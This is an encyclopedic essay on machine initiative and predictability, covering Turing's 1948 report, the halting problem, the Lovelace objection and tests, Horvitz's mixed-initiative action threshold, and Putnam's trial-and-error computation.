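# Machine initiative and predictability: can systems that revise their own outputs remain controllable?

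## Turing's distinction between discipline and initiative

Machine initiative is whatever a machine contributes beyond carrying out people's instructions. The idea goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954). His 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery" divided intelligence into discipline, the exact carrying out of instructions, and initiative, everything else that intelligence needs. Later philosophers and engineers gave "initiative" narrower meanings. A machine that changes its answers, its rules, its own code or its plans seems harder to predict and control than one that only follows instructions. Whether it is depends on what the machine changes and on who is trying to predict or control it.

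Turing wrote the report for the National Physical Laboratory in London, where he had been designing an electronic computer, the ACE. His director, Sir Charles Darwin, thought it a "schoolboy essay", according to *Evolutionary Turing in the Context of Evolutionary Machines* (2013), and it stayed unpublished until 1968. A 1969 edition garbled several passages and misdated the work to 1947. Copeland (2004) took his text in *The Essential Turing* from the laboratory's own document.

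### Programs, universal machines and the halting problem

A program is a list of instructions so explicit that following it takes no judgement. In 1936, Turing wrote programs as tables for an imaginary machine that reads and prints symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time. Each row of a table gives the symbol to print, the one-square move to make and the state to enter next when the machine is in a particular state and reads a particular symbol. Four rows are enough to make a machine print 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. The table determines everything the machine does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, he called such machines automatic and distinguished them from "choice machines", which need human input as they run.

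Some tables describe a machine that can do the work of all the others. An operator writes another machine's table, in code, on the tape of this universal machine. The universal machine then finds the row that applies, carries it out, records the new state, and looks for the next row. Its own table never changes. The modern computer is a practical version of this machine, so the same hardware can run a payroll and play chess.

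In the 1930s a "computer" was a clerk who calculated by rote from a method that somebody else had supplied. Turing wrote in the 1948 report that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, "and subject to strict discipline, is in effect a universal ...". He called a man working from written rules in this way a paper machine. The clerk does not skip a line, improve the method, or stop because the sum looks absurd. Turing also imagined an adult trained only in this discipline, who would have no common sense, would obey ridiculous orders without flinching, and would sink into a coma when the orders ran out.

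Perfect discipline does not make a machine perfectly predictable. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. No program can do this for every case, though some cases are easy; the four-row machine above obviously runs for ever. Watching the machine doesn't settle the matter either. Copeland points out that a machine still running after a year may stop tomorrow or never. Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024) show in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that Turing's paper never mentions halting. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever print a given symbol, which is nearly the same result. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar argument about halting in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name in print in 1958.

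So people cannot fully predict even machines with no initiative. Anyone who objects that initiative makes machines unpredictable has to take this existing limit into account.

### Initiative as a residue

Late in the report, Turing wrote that converting a brain or a machine into a universal machine is the most extreme form of discipline, and that without something like it nobody could communicate with the result. But discipline, he argued, does not produce intelligence by itself. "That which is required in addition we call initiative", he wrote, admitting that this sentence would "have to serve as a definition". This defines initiative only as whatever intelligence requires beyond discipline, and leaves open whether that is one ability or many. He thought the task for research was to discover what initiative is in people and then try to copy it in machines.

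An example from earlier in his report shows what Turing meant by initiative and why it can lead to mistakes. The schoolboy Gauss, told to add 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54, is supposed to have written down 483 at once, because he saw that the terms rose in equal steps and used a shortcut. Turing then asked the reader to suppose that the teacher sets several such sums and slips in 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 100 + 112 + 122 + … + 199, where one term is 112 instead of 111. Gauss might well apply the shortcut again and answer 1887. The right answer is 1888, and a duller child who added the terms one by one would probably get it. Numerico, in *The New Machine*, sees the central dilemma of Turing's report as this choice between a machine that is the "queen" of discipline and one that has some initiative but risks making mistakes.

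Turing saw two ways to give a machine both discipline and initiative. One, which he called the direct method, starts with a fully disciplined machine, an ordinary programmable computer, and adds initiative to it. Programmers let the machine make more and more "choices" or "decisions", until its behaviour follows from a small number of general principles. At that point, he wrote, interference would no longer be necessary and the machine would have "grown up". He used "interference" to mean any outside change to a running machine, including new instructions. The word "necessary" matters a good deal for control, because a machine that no longer needs correction may still accept it, and Turing doesn't discuss whether a grown-up machine would.

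The other way is to start with an unorganised machine, whose parts are connected more or less at random, and train discipline and initiative into it together. Turing's model for this was the infant cortex. He thought researchers should try both approaches.

He also said that problems of the form "Find a number n such that …" call for initiative. These include requests for a program that calculates some function to a given accuracy within a given time, because programs can be numbered and the task is then to find a number with a certain property. The simplest method is to try 1, 2, 3 and so on. Turing reckoned that the number would normally lie between 2^1000 and 2^1,000,000, and the lower of these is about 10^301. Elsewhere in the report he calculated that a machine that completes each step in the time light takes to cross a centimetre would manage about 10^20 steps in a hundred years. Trying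 every number is therefore hopeless, and the machine needs a better way to search. He suggested building a system of logic into it and having it work through possible proofs until it reached a theorem whose form guarantees a solution.

The person who sets the problem can only partly predict the result. They don't know which number the search will find, but they know it must have the property they wrote after "such that", and they can often check that it does. If they forgot to include a requirement, the search may return a number that doesn't meet it.

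### One step of the pleasure–pain machine

Turing tried the second route by hand. His "P-type" machine (the letter seems to stand for pleasure and pain) has a table of situations, and some of the entries start as U, for uncertain. When the machine reaches a situation marked U, a random digit, 0 or 1, decides which of two situations comes next. The machine records this choice as a tentative entry and uses it again whenever the situation recurs. The trainer can then send a pain signal, which resets all tentative entries to U, or a pleasure signal, which makes them all permanent. Turing proposed writing the tentative entries in pencil and the permanent ones in ink.

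Turing's worked example has five situations. From situation s, the machine goes to the remainder of either 2s or 2s + 1 after division by five, so situation 3 leads to 1 or 2. In the run he printed, the machine went from 3 to 1 and from 1 back to 3. It recorded both choices tentatively and was stuck in a loop, with the visible actions B, A, B, A, B, A. A pain signal then erased the tentative entries. At situation 1 the machine made a new random choice and went to 2, which broke the loop.

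*Evolutionary Turing in the Context of Evolutionary Machines* classes this as an early form of reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward and penalty. The trainer doesn't know what the next random digit will be and doesn't need to, because the pain signal works the same way whichever digit the machine draws. Numerico stresses that the judgment of each choice comes from outside the machine. However, the signals are imprecise, because each one affects every tentative entry at once, whether good or bad.

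How far such training goes is less clear. Turing turned a larger P-type machine, with about a thousand situations and an added memory, into a universal machine, but he called his technique "perhaps a little disappointing". He first ran the machine under continuous pain and recorded its actions for some thousands of moments, until he could tell at any time which situation it was in. He then worked out on paper which entries he wanted, and applied pain and pleasure until the table matched. He got the machine to do what he wanted by first making it predictable to himself. This was one man's experiment with pencil and paper, and he wanted electronic machines before taking it further, but it is a reason not to conclude too much from the five-situation example.

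### Predictability and control

In the report's last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people can therefore disagree about the same object because one of them has found out its rules. Turing described a small chess test in which a poor player faces either another poor player or a paper machine worked by an operator, and may find it hard to tell which. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, see the remark about the observer's state of mind as the reason Turing gave a human judge such a role in his tests of machine intelligence.

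In Turing's chess test, the machine's unpredictability depends on the observer as well as the machine, since B has all of its rules on paper and C has none. This matters for how his remark applies to control. Taken at face value, the remark implies that the more intelligent a machine seems to observers, the less they can foresee what it will do. If control depends on foresight, more intelligent machines would then be harder to control, and Turing himself discussed the prospect of machines getting out of hand in later talks. The chess test, however, doesn't address whether B could stop the machine by no longer carrying out its rules.

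Predictability is how well a specified observer can say beforehand, at a specified level of detail, what a system will do. Control is a responsible person's ability to stop, correct or redirect the system in time to matter. A system can have either one with very little of the other.

Predicting a system is different from controlling it. Suppose a thermostat switches a room's heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Nobody can predict the exact temperature at ten past three, because people open doors and the sun comes out. But if the heater is strong enough and the day isn't hot, the temperature will stay close to that range, and anyone who dislikes the range can change it by turning the dial. A rock dropped from 20 metres is easy to predict. Ignoring air resistance, it will land after 2.0 seconds at about 20 metres per second, but nobody can steer it once it has been dropped.

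Using a thermostat still requires prediction, but only of the range the temperature will stay within, not its exact course. The user must also know what turning the dial will do, or they would have no control. A person in charge of a system mostly needs to foresee how it will respond when they intervene. Turing had something similar in mind when he compared the builder of an intelligent machine to a teacher, who has a rough idea of what a pupil might do but doesn't expect to foresee the details.

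*Unpredictability of AI* (2019) grants that one can usually predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing its intermediate steps, yet concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI permanently impossible. That may be right, but unpredictable steps alone don't prove it, as the thermostat shows. The argument must also establish that nobody can set reliable bounds on the outcome. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines AI predictability more usefully, as the extent to which people can anticipate key indicators of a system's validity. It adds that people often don't need to anticipate the system's full behaviour, and that original output is one reason to use AI.

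Systems that do not revise themselves can also behave unpredictably. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) describes this problem in "frozen" systems, which learn from data beforehand and stay fixed while in use. Where the data represented a complicated pattern poorly, a barely noticeable change in the input can abruptly change the output. A fair test of how much self-revision reduces predictability would compare a revising system with a frozen one rather than with an ideal clerk.

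### Four things a system can revise

A system can revise itself in several ways, which create different problems for the person in charge. A delivery van's navigation system can illustrate all of them.

- It can revise its answer. The screen gives an arrival time of 4.10 and later replaces it with 4.25. A computation with a fixed output gives one answer, marks it as final and stops; this one doesn't, and a dispatcher who acted on the first figure has a problem even though every rule in the system is the same as before.
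- It can revise its policy, the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it has observed. After a month of jams, the system starts to avoid the bridge before nine o'clock. Turing's pleasure–pain machine works at this level, since each pencilled entry changes what it will do when the same situation comes round again.
- It can revise its own code, or its weights, the numbers inside a trained network that determine its output. Here the system rewrites the very routine that learned to avoid the bridge. In a lecture of 1947 Turing had already imagined instruction tables that altered themselves "out of all recognition" while still doing worthwhile work. An engineer who approved the old routine has not approved the new one.
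- It can revise its means to a goal. A road closes and the system takes another, with the destination unchanged. The policy may be unchanged as well, if it was always "take the fastest open road". Somebody who specified only the destination may still object to the road.

Changes to policy, code, weights or stored memory all count as self-modification, though the boundaries are less firm than this list suggests. Turing called talk of a machine modifying itself "really a nonsensical form of phraseology", though a convenient one. Strictly speaking, the machine never changes, because a full description of it already covers everything it will do from every possible starting point, including any rewriting of its instructions. The phrase makes sense only after somebody has divided the machine's operations into normal and self-modifying ones, and Turing added that this division needs great care.

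The same difficulty arises in hardware. A universal machine keeps its instructions and its results in the same memory, so writing a new answer and writing a new instruction are physically the same act. They differ in whether a later step executes the symbols. A rule such as "it may change its answers but never its code" therefore has no effect until someone defines which part of the memory counts as code and can stop the machine from writing there.

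## How philosophers and engineers define initiative

Turing defined initiative only as whatever intelligence needs beyond discipline, so later writers had to work out what a machine with initiative would do. Philosophers have mostly asked whether a machine can originate anything, while engineers have mostly asked when a machine should act before being told to. The two groups can reach opposite conclusions about whether the same program has initiative.

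Suppose a landlord is drafting a tenancy agreement in a word processor. Clause 3 sets the rent at £900 a month, but clause 11 gives the annual rent as £10,200, when twelve times £900 is £10,800. Without being asked to check anything, the word processor proposes changing clause 11 to £10,800, and the landlord can accept or reject the change. The proposal would be wrong if the landlord and the tenant had agreed on £850 a month, because the mistake would then be in clause 3.

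Two quite different programs could make this proposal. One uses a programmer's rule that multiplies any monthly sum by twelve and compares the result with the yearly sum. The other sends the text to a language model, a network trained on a great deal of writing to continue a text, and no programmer wrote a rule about rent.

### Lovelace's denial and Turing's replies

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wanted to prevent "exaggerated ideas" of its powers (quoted in Proudfoot, 2020, *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*). She wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

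The word processor with the rent rule fits her description well. The landlord didn't request the change, but the programmer did, by writing a general rule for every agreement anyone would type. The language model fits less well because, although engineers ordered the training, none of them could have written out the steps that lead from this agreement to this correction. The correction therefore isn't obviously something they "know how to order".

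In 1946 the mathematician Douglas Hartree wrote that computers "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". Lovelace's sentence is weaker, because it doesn't strictly limit a machine to what people know how to order. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon who debated with Turing in public, objected in 1949 that a machine answers only the problems people give it, by a method its operator arranged beforehand. All three were concerned with where a machine's behaviour comes from, and none of them claimed that people can always foresee it. A machine that only carries out orders could still surprise everybody without originating anything in their sense.

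Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, listed "have initiative" among the things people say no machine will ever do. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which had narrow purposes and little storage. He replied to Lovelace that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to believe machines could originate anything, but didn't prove that they couldn't. Hartree had also left open whether later equipment might "think for itself". Turing added that Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so if some machine that moves between distinct states can originate something, the Engine could have done so too, given enough storage and speed and the right program. This argument is conditional, and a critic can deny that any such machine exists.

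Turing then replaced Lovelace's claim with a different one, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He wrote that machines surprised him all the time, largely because he worked out what to expect in a "hurried, slipshod fashion", for instance by assuming that the voltage at two points was the same. This is a weak reply to Lovelace, because surprise that comes from a person's own mistake doesn't show that the machine originated anything. Proudfoot reads Turing as accepting that this kind of surprise has no philosophical consequence.

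Turing made a better point about why people doubt that machines could surprise them. He thought they assume that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once, so that anyone who knows the program knows what it will do. He put the number of possible states of the computer then running at Manchester at about 2^165,000. Someone with a complete table of those states could predict everything the computer did, but nobody could draw one up. So although carelessness causes some surprises, like the one about the voltages, no amount of care would prevent others.

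Turing (1951) gave a more careful answer in *A Transcript of Turing's Lecture*, the text of a BBC talk of 15 May. He granted that a machine can do only what people order, since anything else would be a mechanical fault, but argued that people need not know what their orders will lead to. If a program results in the machine "doing something interesting which we had not anticipated", he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated something. The word "interesting" excludes the bus and a machine that prints random digits.

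This definition does make unpredictability part of initiative. How it applies to the landlord's case depends on who "we" are and how much detail they have to anticipate. The programmer who wrote the rent rule anticipated every correction of this type, so the rule originates nothing, even if the landlord is surprised. The language model's engineers may have expected it to catch inconsistent figures now and then, but they certainly did not expect it to change clause 11 of this agreement to £10,800. Whether they anticipated the proposal therefore depends on the level of detail required, which Turing didn't specify.

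Turing wrote in 1950 that people sometimes describe a computer that throws an electronic die as having free will, though he wouldn't use the phrase himself. An observer can't normally tell such a computer from one that takes its "random" choices from the digits of π. In a text from about 1951, quoted by Proudfoot, he proposed giving a learning machine a tape of random 0s and 1s to settle its choices. An experimenter could steer the machine's development by faking the digits at, say, ten places. About one machine in 1,024 (2^10) with a truly random tape would make the same ten choices by chance. That machine and the faked one would look equally free to a visitor, even though the experimenter had controlled one of them.

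Turing also distinguished two kinds of machine error. An error of functioning occurs when a fault makes the machine behave differently from how it was designed to. An error of conclusion occurs when a machine that is working correctly produces a false statement. If the agreed rent was £850, the word processor has made an error of conclusion, even though it has no fault.

### The Lovelace test

Lovelace had asked for more than surprising a bystander, which is fairly easy. The philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord summarised her argument in MIT Technology Review as saying that creating something requires at least originating it, and computers only do what programs order. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) complained that Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation,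 encourages trickery, and that the builders of such programs know they have only fooled people. Their "Lovelace test" therefore makes the designer the judge, and a machine passes when its designer cannot account for how it produced its output.

Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, restates the test as three conditions:

- The machine produces an output.
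- The output comes from processes that the machine can repeat, and not from a hardware fluke.
- The designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it.

Vice includes a further requirement in its account, that the designers did not engineer the machine to produce this output.

The rent rule fails because its author can point to the line of code. The language model's engineers can describe its training, but they usually can't say why it corrected clause 11 and not clause 3.

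Riedl reports the objection that anyone with the resources to build a machine could, given enough time, also explain what it does. This would rule out the language model as well. Even a machine that learns would fail, because its designer could deduce what data it must have learned from. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what counts as an explanation. The engineers could replay every multiplication that led to "£10,800", and if that counts, no computer will ever pass. But a replay of billions of multiplications doesn't show why the model chose clause 11. If an explanation has to give a reason that would also cover the next agreement, far too many language model outputs pass, including trivial ones and mistakes. Oddly, a proposal that passed on Monday would also stop passing if a researcher worked out on Friday why the model chose clause 11.

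Being unable to explain an output is also different from being unable to predict it. If the maker of the word processor plants errors in 1,000 agreements and the language model flags 950 of them, the maker can predict fairly well how the model will do on similar agreements without understanding how it finds the errors. Conversely, a programmer may be able to explain a chess program's move line by line and still not have predicted it. The Lovelace test therefore makes inexplicability a condition of initiative but leaves open how predictable the machine is. In 1950, Turing already wanted "machine" to cover devices that work even though their builders, having used largely experimental methods, cannot satisfactorily describe how.

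Riedl's own replacement, the Lovelace 2.0 test, drops the requirement about explanation. A human evaluator asks for a type of artefact, such as a story, and sets constraints on it. One of his examples is a love story that must also include an alien kidnapping, a heroine who rescues the world, and a cat that can talk. A referee vetoes demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. Each evaluator starts with one constraint, adds another every round and stops when the machine fails. The machine's score is the average number of rounds it passes. If three evaluators stop it at rounds 3, 5 and 4, it has passed 2, 4 and 3 rounds, which averages 3. (Riedl's printed formula averages the failed rounds, and so comes out one too high.)

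In 2014 Riedl wrote that no existing story generator could pass his test. Chatbots now write the kind of story it requires on demand. The test can't be applied to the landlord's word processor, because the evaluator requests everything the machine makes. It measures how well a machine fulfils an open-ended request, which is close to Turing's problems of the form "Find a number n such that …" and quite different from acting unasked.

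### Initiative in the eye of the observer

Bringsjord and his colleagues look for initiative in the relation between a machine and its designer. Proudfoot, a philosopher who has written several studies of Turing, looks for it in the relation between a machine and its teacher. Kugel and Ammon look for it inside the machine, and hold that it goes beyond computation.

Proudfoot starts from Turing's 1948 remark that intelligence is an "emotional" concept, one that we apply partly because of our own state of mind. Philosophers now call such concepts response-dependent. Colour is the usual example. A thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. A theory of this kind must specify who is normal and which conditions count. For intelligence, Proudfoot takes both from the imitation game. A computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an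 average interrogator who may ask it about almost anything. The restriction to the actual world rules out a well-known counterexample, an imaginary machine that looks up a stored reply to every possible conversation, because there are too many conversations for such a table to exist.

Proudfoot argues in a 2017 chapter that Turing treated free will the same way. Many philosophers in his day understood free will as the power to originate one's own actions, so she reads the complaints of Lovelace, Hartree and Jefferson as complaints that machines lack free will. In her 2020 paper, she proposes that a computer is the ultimate origin of its actions if, in the actual world, it appears so to average educators who are teaching it to generalise from experience. An "average" educator may be an excellent teacher, but has no detailed knowledge of what goes on inside the machine. Turing wanted to forbid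 the machine's schoolmaster any such knowledge. Proudfoot also connects this view with his 1948 report, where she reads the machine that has "grown up" and acquired initiative as the source of its own behaviour.

The formula gives only a sufficient condition, so it doesn't settle the case of a landlord who opens the word processor for the first time. Suppose instead that he has spent months accepting and rejecting its arithmetic corrections, and that the program learns from his decisions. It then proposes that the notice period in clause 7 should match the one in clause 15. He never taught it anything about notice periods, and the suggestion strikes him as the program's own. On Proudfoot's reading, his response counts, but that of an engineer who knows the network's inner workings doesn't.

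This requires some unpredictability, but less than the word "surprise" suggests. In 1950 Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine may "still be able to some extent to predict his pupil's behaviour". The landlord can expect sensible corrections in general without expecting this particular one.

Copeland, writing in 2013, explained Turing's position differently. Turing had observed that a fully determined machine can appear random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. Copeland takes the point of such a machine to be that it could imitate a brain convincingly even if real brains are partly random, though its apparent free will would be what Turing called a "mere sham". Proudfoot answers that Turing was inclined to say the machine *had* originated something, not just that it gave a good imitation. She adds that if free will is response-dependent, a machine's apparent freedom is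 no more a sham than the redness of an object made of colourless particles.

The text of the broadcast doesn't fully support either Copeland or Proudfoot. Turing offered "two ways out" of the dispute about free will and determinism. Either our feeling of free will is an illusion, or we really have free will but nothing in our behaviour reveals it. He didn't know how anyone could decide between these, and he called a machine's imitation a sham only in the second case, which weakens Copeland's use of the phrase. If Turing had believed that being free consists in appearing free, he would have had a third way out, but he didn't list it. Proudfoot's theory may still be a good one, but this omission makes it harder to be sure that Turing held it.

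The approach also faces a general objection based on the philosopher John Searle's view that a state is genuinely mental only if it exists independently of any observer. For him, a machine that only seems to its teacher to originate things doesn't originate them at all. Proudfoot replies to critics of this sort that normal observers and normal conditions give the judgement an objective basis. She also asks whether moral responsibility needs a more substantial kind of free will, and says this is an old worry that defenders of similar theories claim to have answered. Even if they have, the landlord's impression that the program thought of the change by itself doesn't affect whether he can reject it.

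### Acting before anyone asks

A landlord whose word processor makes the same correction to every tenancy agreement will expect it by the hundredth. If a machine originates something only when it surprises its user, the word processor no longer originates anything, even though its program may not have changed. An engineer would say that it shows as much initiative as ever, because it still acts before anyone asks. This view is compatible with the computing pioneer Arthur Samuel's position that machines have no will of their own.

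In a much-cited 1995 survey, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings listed four properties of a software agent. It runs without people directing each step (autonomy), communicates with people or other agents (social ability), responds to changes around it (reactivity), and takes the initiative in pursuit of goals rather than only responding to events (pro-activeness).

The landlord can't tell from one proposal whether a program is reactive or pro-active. A rule that runs whenever somebody types a yearly sum only responds to an event. A program that compares possible actions by how likely each is to make the agreement consistent is goal-directed, but here it does exactly what the rule does. The difference appears when something blocks the usual action. If a solicitor has locked clause 11, the rule does nothing further, while the goal-directed program might propose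 a note in the margin or a message to the solicitor. An observer who knows the goal can predict that the program will keep working towards consistent figures, but will find it harder to predict how. Pro-activeness may lead to unpredictability in this way, but Wooldridge and Jennings did not make unpredictability part of the definition.

People who design conversations between humans and computers use "initiative" in yet another sense, to mean leading the exchange. A telephone line that asks for a departure station, a destination and a date in a fixed order leads throughout, whereas a search box lets the user lead. In a mixed-initiative dialogue, either party can take the lead. A caller can interrupt the questions to ask whether the train has a restaurant car, and the system can interrupt to say that the last train has gone. In the same way, the word processor takes the lead when it proposes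 its change, and the landlord takes it back by continuing to type.

### Horvitz's threshold

In 1999 user-interface researchers were debating whether to build agents that watch users and act for them, or better tools for users to do things directly. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, proposed combining the two. He thought agents of the time often misjudged what users wanted, acted at bad moments, ignored the downsides of acting, and gave users too few ways to guide or repair the result. In response he set out twelve principles, which Mutlu still teaches in a university course as the foundational framework for proactive systems. The paper centres on a rule for deciding when a program should act unasked.

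The program first estimates the probability p that the user has a certain goal, given the evidence. There are then four possible outcomes, since the user either has the goal or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Somebody gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. For a version of the word processor that changes clause 11 by itself, the utilities might be these:

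| | Landlord wants the change | Landlord doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Program makes the change | 1 | 0 |
| Program does nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

Doing nothing when the landlord wants the change scores 0.4 and not 0, because he may still find the mistake himself.

The expected utility of an option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how probable they are:

Expected utility of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

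Expected utility of not acting = p × u(no act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(no act, unwanted)

The program should act when the first figure is larger. Horvitz leaves the algebra to the reader, but it is short. At the threshold p* the two are equal, and collecting the terms in p* on one side and those in 1 − p* on the other gives

p* × [u(act, wanted) − u(no act, wanted)] = (1 − p*) × [u(no act, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted)]

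The left bracket is the benefit of a welcome action, B. The right bracket is the cost of an unwelcome one, C. So p* × B = (1 − p*) × C, and therefore p* = C / (C + B), or in full

p* = [u(no act, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted)] / {[u(no act, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted)] + [u(act, wanted) − u(no act, wanted)]}

With the numbers in the table, C is 1 − 0 = 1 and B is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so p* = 1/1.6 = 0.625. If the program estimates the probability at 0.7, the expected utility is 0.7 for acting and 0.58 for doing nothing, so it should act. At 0.5, the figures are 0.5 and 0.7, so it should leave the document alone. The derivation assumes that B and C are both positive. If a welcome action brings no benefit, the program has no reason to act at any probability.

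The threshold shifts with circumstances. A landlord in a hurry is less likely to spot the mistake, so the utility of doing nothing when he wants the change might fall from 0.4 to 0.1, which lowers the threshold to about 0.53. Horvitz gives the example of a larger screen, where an unwanted calendar window covers less of what the user is looking at. This makes mistakes less harmful and also lowers the threshold. The threshold rises when the user is concentrating deeply on another task, because interruptions are then more disruptive.

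A program can also ask. Horvitz adds asking as a third option with two utilities of its own. Suppose that a question the landlord welcomes scores 0.85, slightly worse than having the change made at once, and that an unwelcome question scores 0.8, much better than an unwelcome change. The same algebra, applied to doing nothing against asking and then to asking against acting, gives two thresholds:

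- Between doing nothing and asking: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.45), or about 0.31.
- Between asking and acting: 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.15), or about 0.84.

Between those values, the program prompts the user for a decision. The landlord's actual word processor proposes a change and waits for a response, so it requires much less confidence than a program that rewrites clause 11 on its own.

The ambiguity in the agreement matters because p has to be the probability that the landlord wants a particular change. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that he wants the figures to agree and, if he does, a two-in-three chance that he wants clause 11 changed. The probability that he wants clause 11 changed to £10,800 is then only 0.6, so the program should not change it unasked, even though he almost certainly wants something done. Following Horvitz's eighth principle, which is to do less but do it correctly, the program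 could instead highlight both figures and let the landlord choose.

A program can take initiative in this way without surprising anyone. Someone who knows the thresholds and can see the program's estimate of p can predict exactly when it will act. The estimate itself is harder to predict. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, monitored people as they read email in Microsoft Outlook and offered to open their calendar or draft an appointment. It estimated p with a text classifier, which his team first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. A user couldn't easily work out in advance how the classifier would score a new message.

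LookOut had several features that made up for this. In manual mode it took no action until the user clicked an icon, but it could show a red tick whenever it would have acted on its own, and hovering over the icon brought up a summary of the intended action. Users could therefore see what the system would do before letting it act on its own. They could also set the utilities, or just the two thresholds. When LookOut couldn't determine a time for a meeting, it showed a suitable day, week or month and left the rest to the user. If a user ignored its question, an animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

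The rule can still lead to bad decisions if the probabilities or utilities are wrong. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.7 for messages where users want help only half the time. With the first table's utilities, the program will act, for a true expected utility of 0.5, when doing nothing would have given 0.7. The utilities matter just as much. Horvitz defines them by their value to the user, but the designer sets the defaults, and a company that wants people to use a new feature has a reason to underrate how much interruptions bother them. The program would then interrupt too often even with perfect probabilities.

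The thresholds also affect how to interpret the rate at which people accept unrequested help. If the probabilities are accurate and the program acts only above 0.625, users will want at least 62.5 per cent of its actions. With a threshold of 0.31 for asking, users might turn down two offers in three even when the program is applying its utilities correctly, so a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that the assistant is bad. A high rate may only mean that the program doesn't offer help when people would have liked it, so a fair trial has to count those missed occasions too. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of whether people wanted the help, since a busy person may dismiss a useful offer without reading it.

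Horvitz reports no such counts for LookOut, but his team measured how long several users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling service themselves. The delay grew with the length of the message, slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. LookOut used this pattern to postpone its offers until the user had probably finished reading. The sample was small, but the finding bears on one of the most common complaints about unrequested help, that it comes while people are still trying to think.

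LookOut also kept learning by storing messages as relevant or irrelevant, based on what the user did after reading them, and retraining its classifier on a schedule the user could set. The user's thresholds and utilities fixed the level of confidence required for the program to act, but retraining could change which messages reached that level. With the same settings, the program might offer help with an email in June when it would not have done so in March.

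## What computation theory says about machines that change their answers

LookOut's retraining changed the rule behind its offers of help. A simpler machine keeps its rule fixed and changes only its answers, and logicians have known since 1965 exactly what such a machine can do. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, began with an ordinary decision procedure, which takes a question, answers yes or no, and stops. He then allowed the procedure to change its answer any finite number of times and did not require it to signal when it had finished. E. Mark Gold published a closely related idea in the same issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*.

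### Answers that settle in the limit

Write g(x, t) for the answer that the machine shows to question x at step t, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The function g has to be computable, which means that an ordinary program can work out g(x, t) for any x and t and then stop. The machine's answer to x is the value that g(x, t) settles on:

answer to x = lim g(x, t) as t → ∞

The limit is 1 if g(x, t) is always 1 from some step on, and 0 if it is always 0 from some step on. The earliest such step is the settling time for x. Putnam calls a question a trial-and-error predicate if some machine can answer it in this way for every x.

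The halting problem, which no ordinary program can solve, has a very short solution of this kind. To find out whether a program p ever stops, the machine displays "no" and starts to run p one step at a time. If p stops, the machine changes the display to "yes". This is what it shows for a program A that stops at step 40 and a program B that never stops:

| Step | Display for A | Display for B |
|---|---|---|
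| 0 | no | no |
| 39 | no | no |
| 40 | yes | no |
| 1,000,000 | yes | no |

The machine ends up right about both programs. The settling time is 40 for A and 0 for B, whose display was correct from the start. But at step 39 the two displays have the same history, so nobody can tell from them which program is about to stop. A "yes" is final as soon as it appears, but an observer who has only the display can never treat a "no" as final, even if it was right all along. Putnam observed that people who always accept the latest answer will make a finite number of mistakes and then be right, without ever being sure that they are.

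Trial and error can't answer every question. One example is whether program p stops on every possible input. A machine might test the inputs in order, display "yes" whenever p has just finished with one of them, and go back to "no" while it waits for the next. If p does stop on every input, the display keeps changing and never settles. No other design would work either, because Putnam proved that the trial-and-error predicates are exactly the questions an ordinary program could answer if it had a complete table of which programs stop, and even with that table it couldn't answer this one. Welch (2014), in *Discrete Transfinite Computation*, points out that this limit applies to any machine that may change each answer only finitely often. He attributes these machines' advantage over ordinary computation to the fact that nobody knows at any given moment whether more changes will come.

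### Why nobody can calculate the settling time

No program can calculate, for every p, a number of steps after which the display will never change, even if we allow the number to be far larger than necessary. Such a number would make the uncertainty matter less, because a person who knew that the display for p would never change after step 5,000 could look at it then and rely on the answer.

Suppose a program could calculate, for every p, a number b(p) at least as large as the settling time. Then this procedure would solve the halting problem:

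1. Calculate b(p).
2. Run p for b(p) steps.
3. If p has stopped, answer "yes". If it hasn't, answer "no".

The "no" would be reliable, because if p stopped after step b(p), the display would change then, contradicting the assumption that b(p) is at least the settling time. A program that calculated b could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

We can prove by contradiction that no program solves the halting problem. Suppose one did, and call it H. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "yes", D runs forever, and if H outputs "no", D stops. When D is given its own text, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop, which is impossible, so H can't exist.

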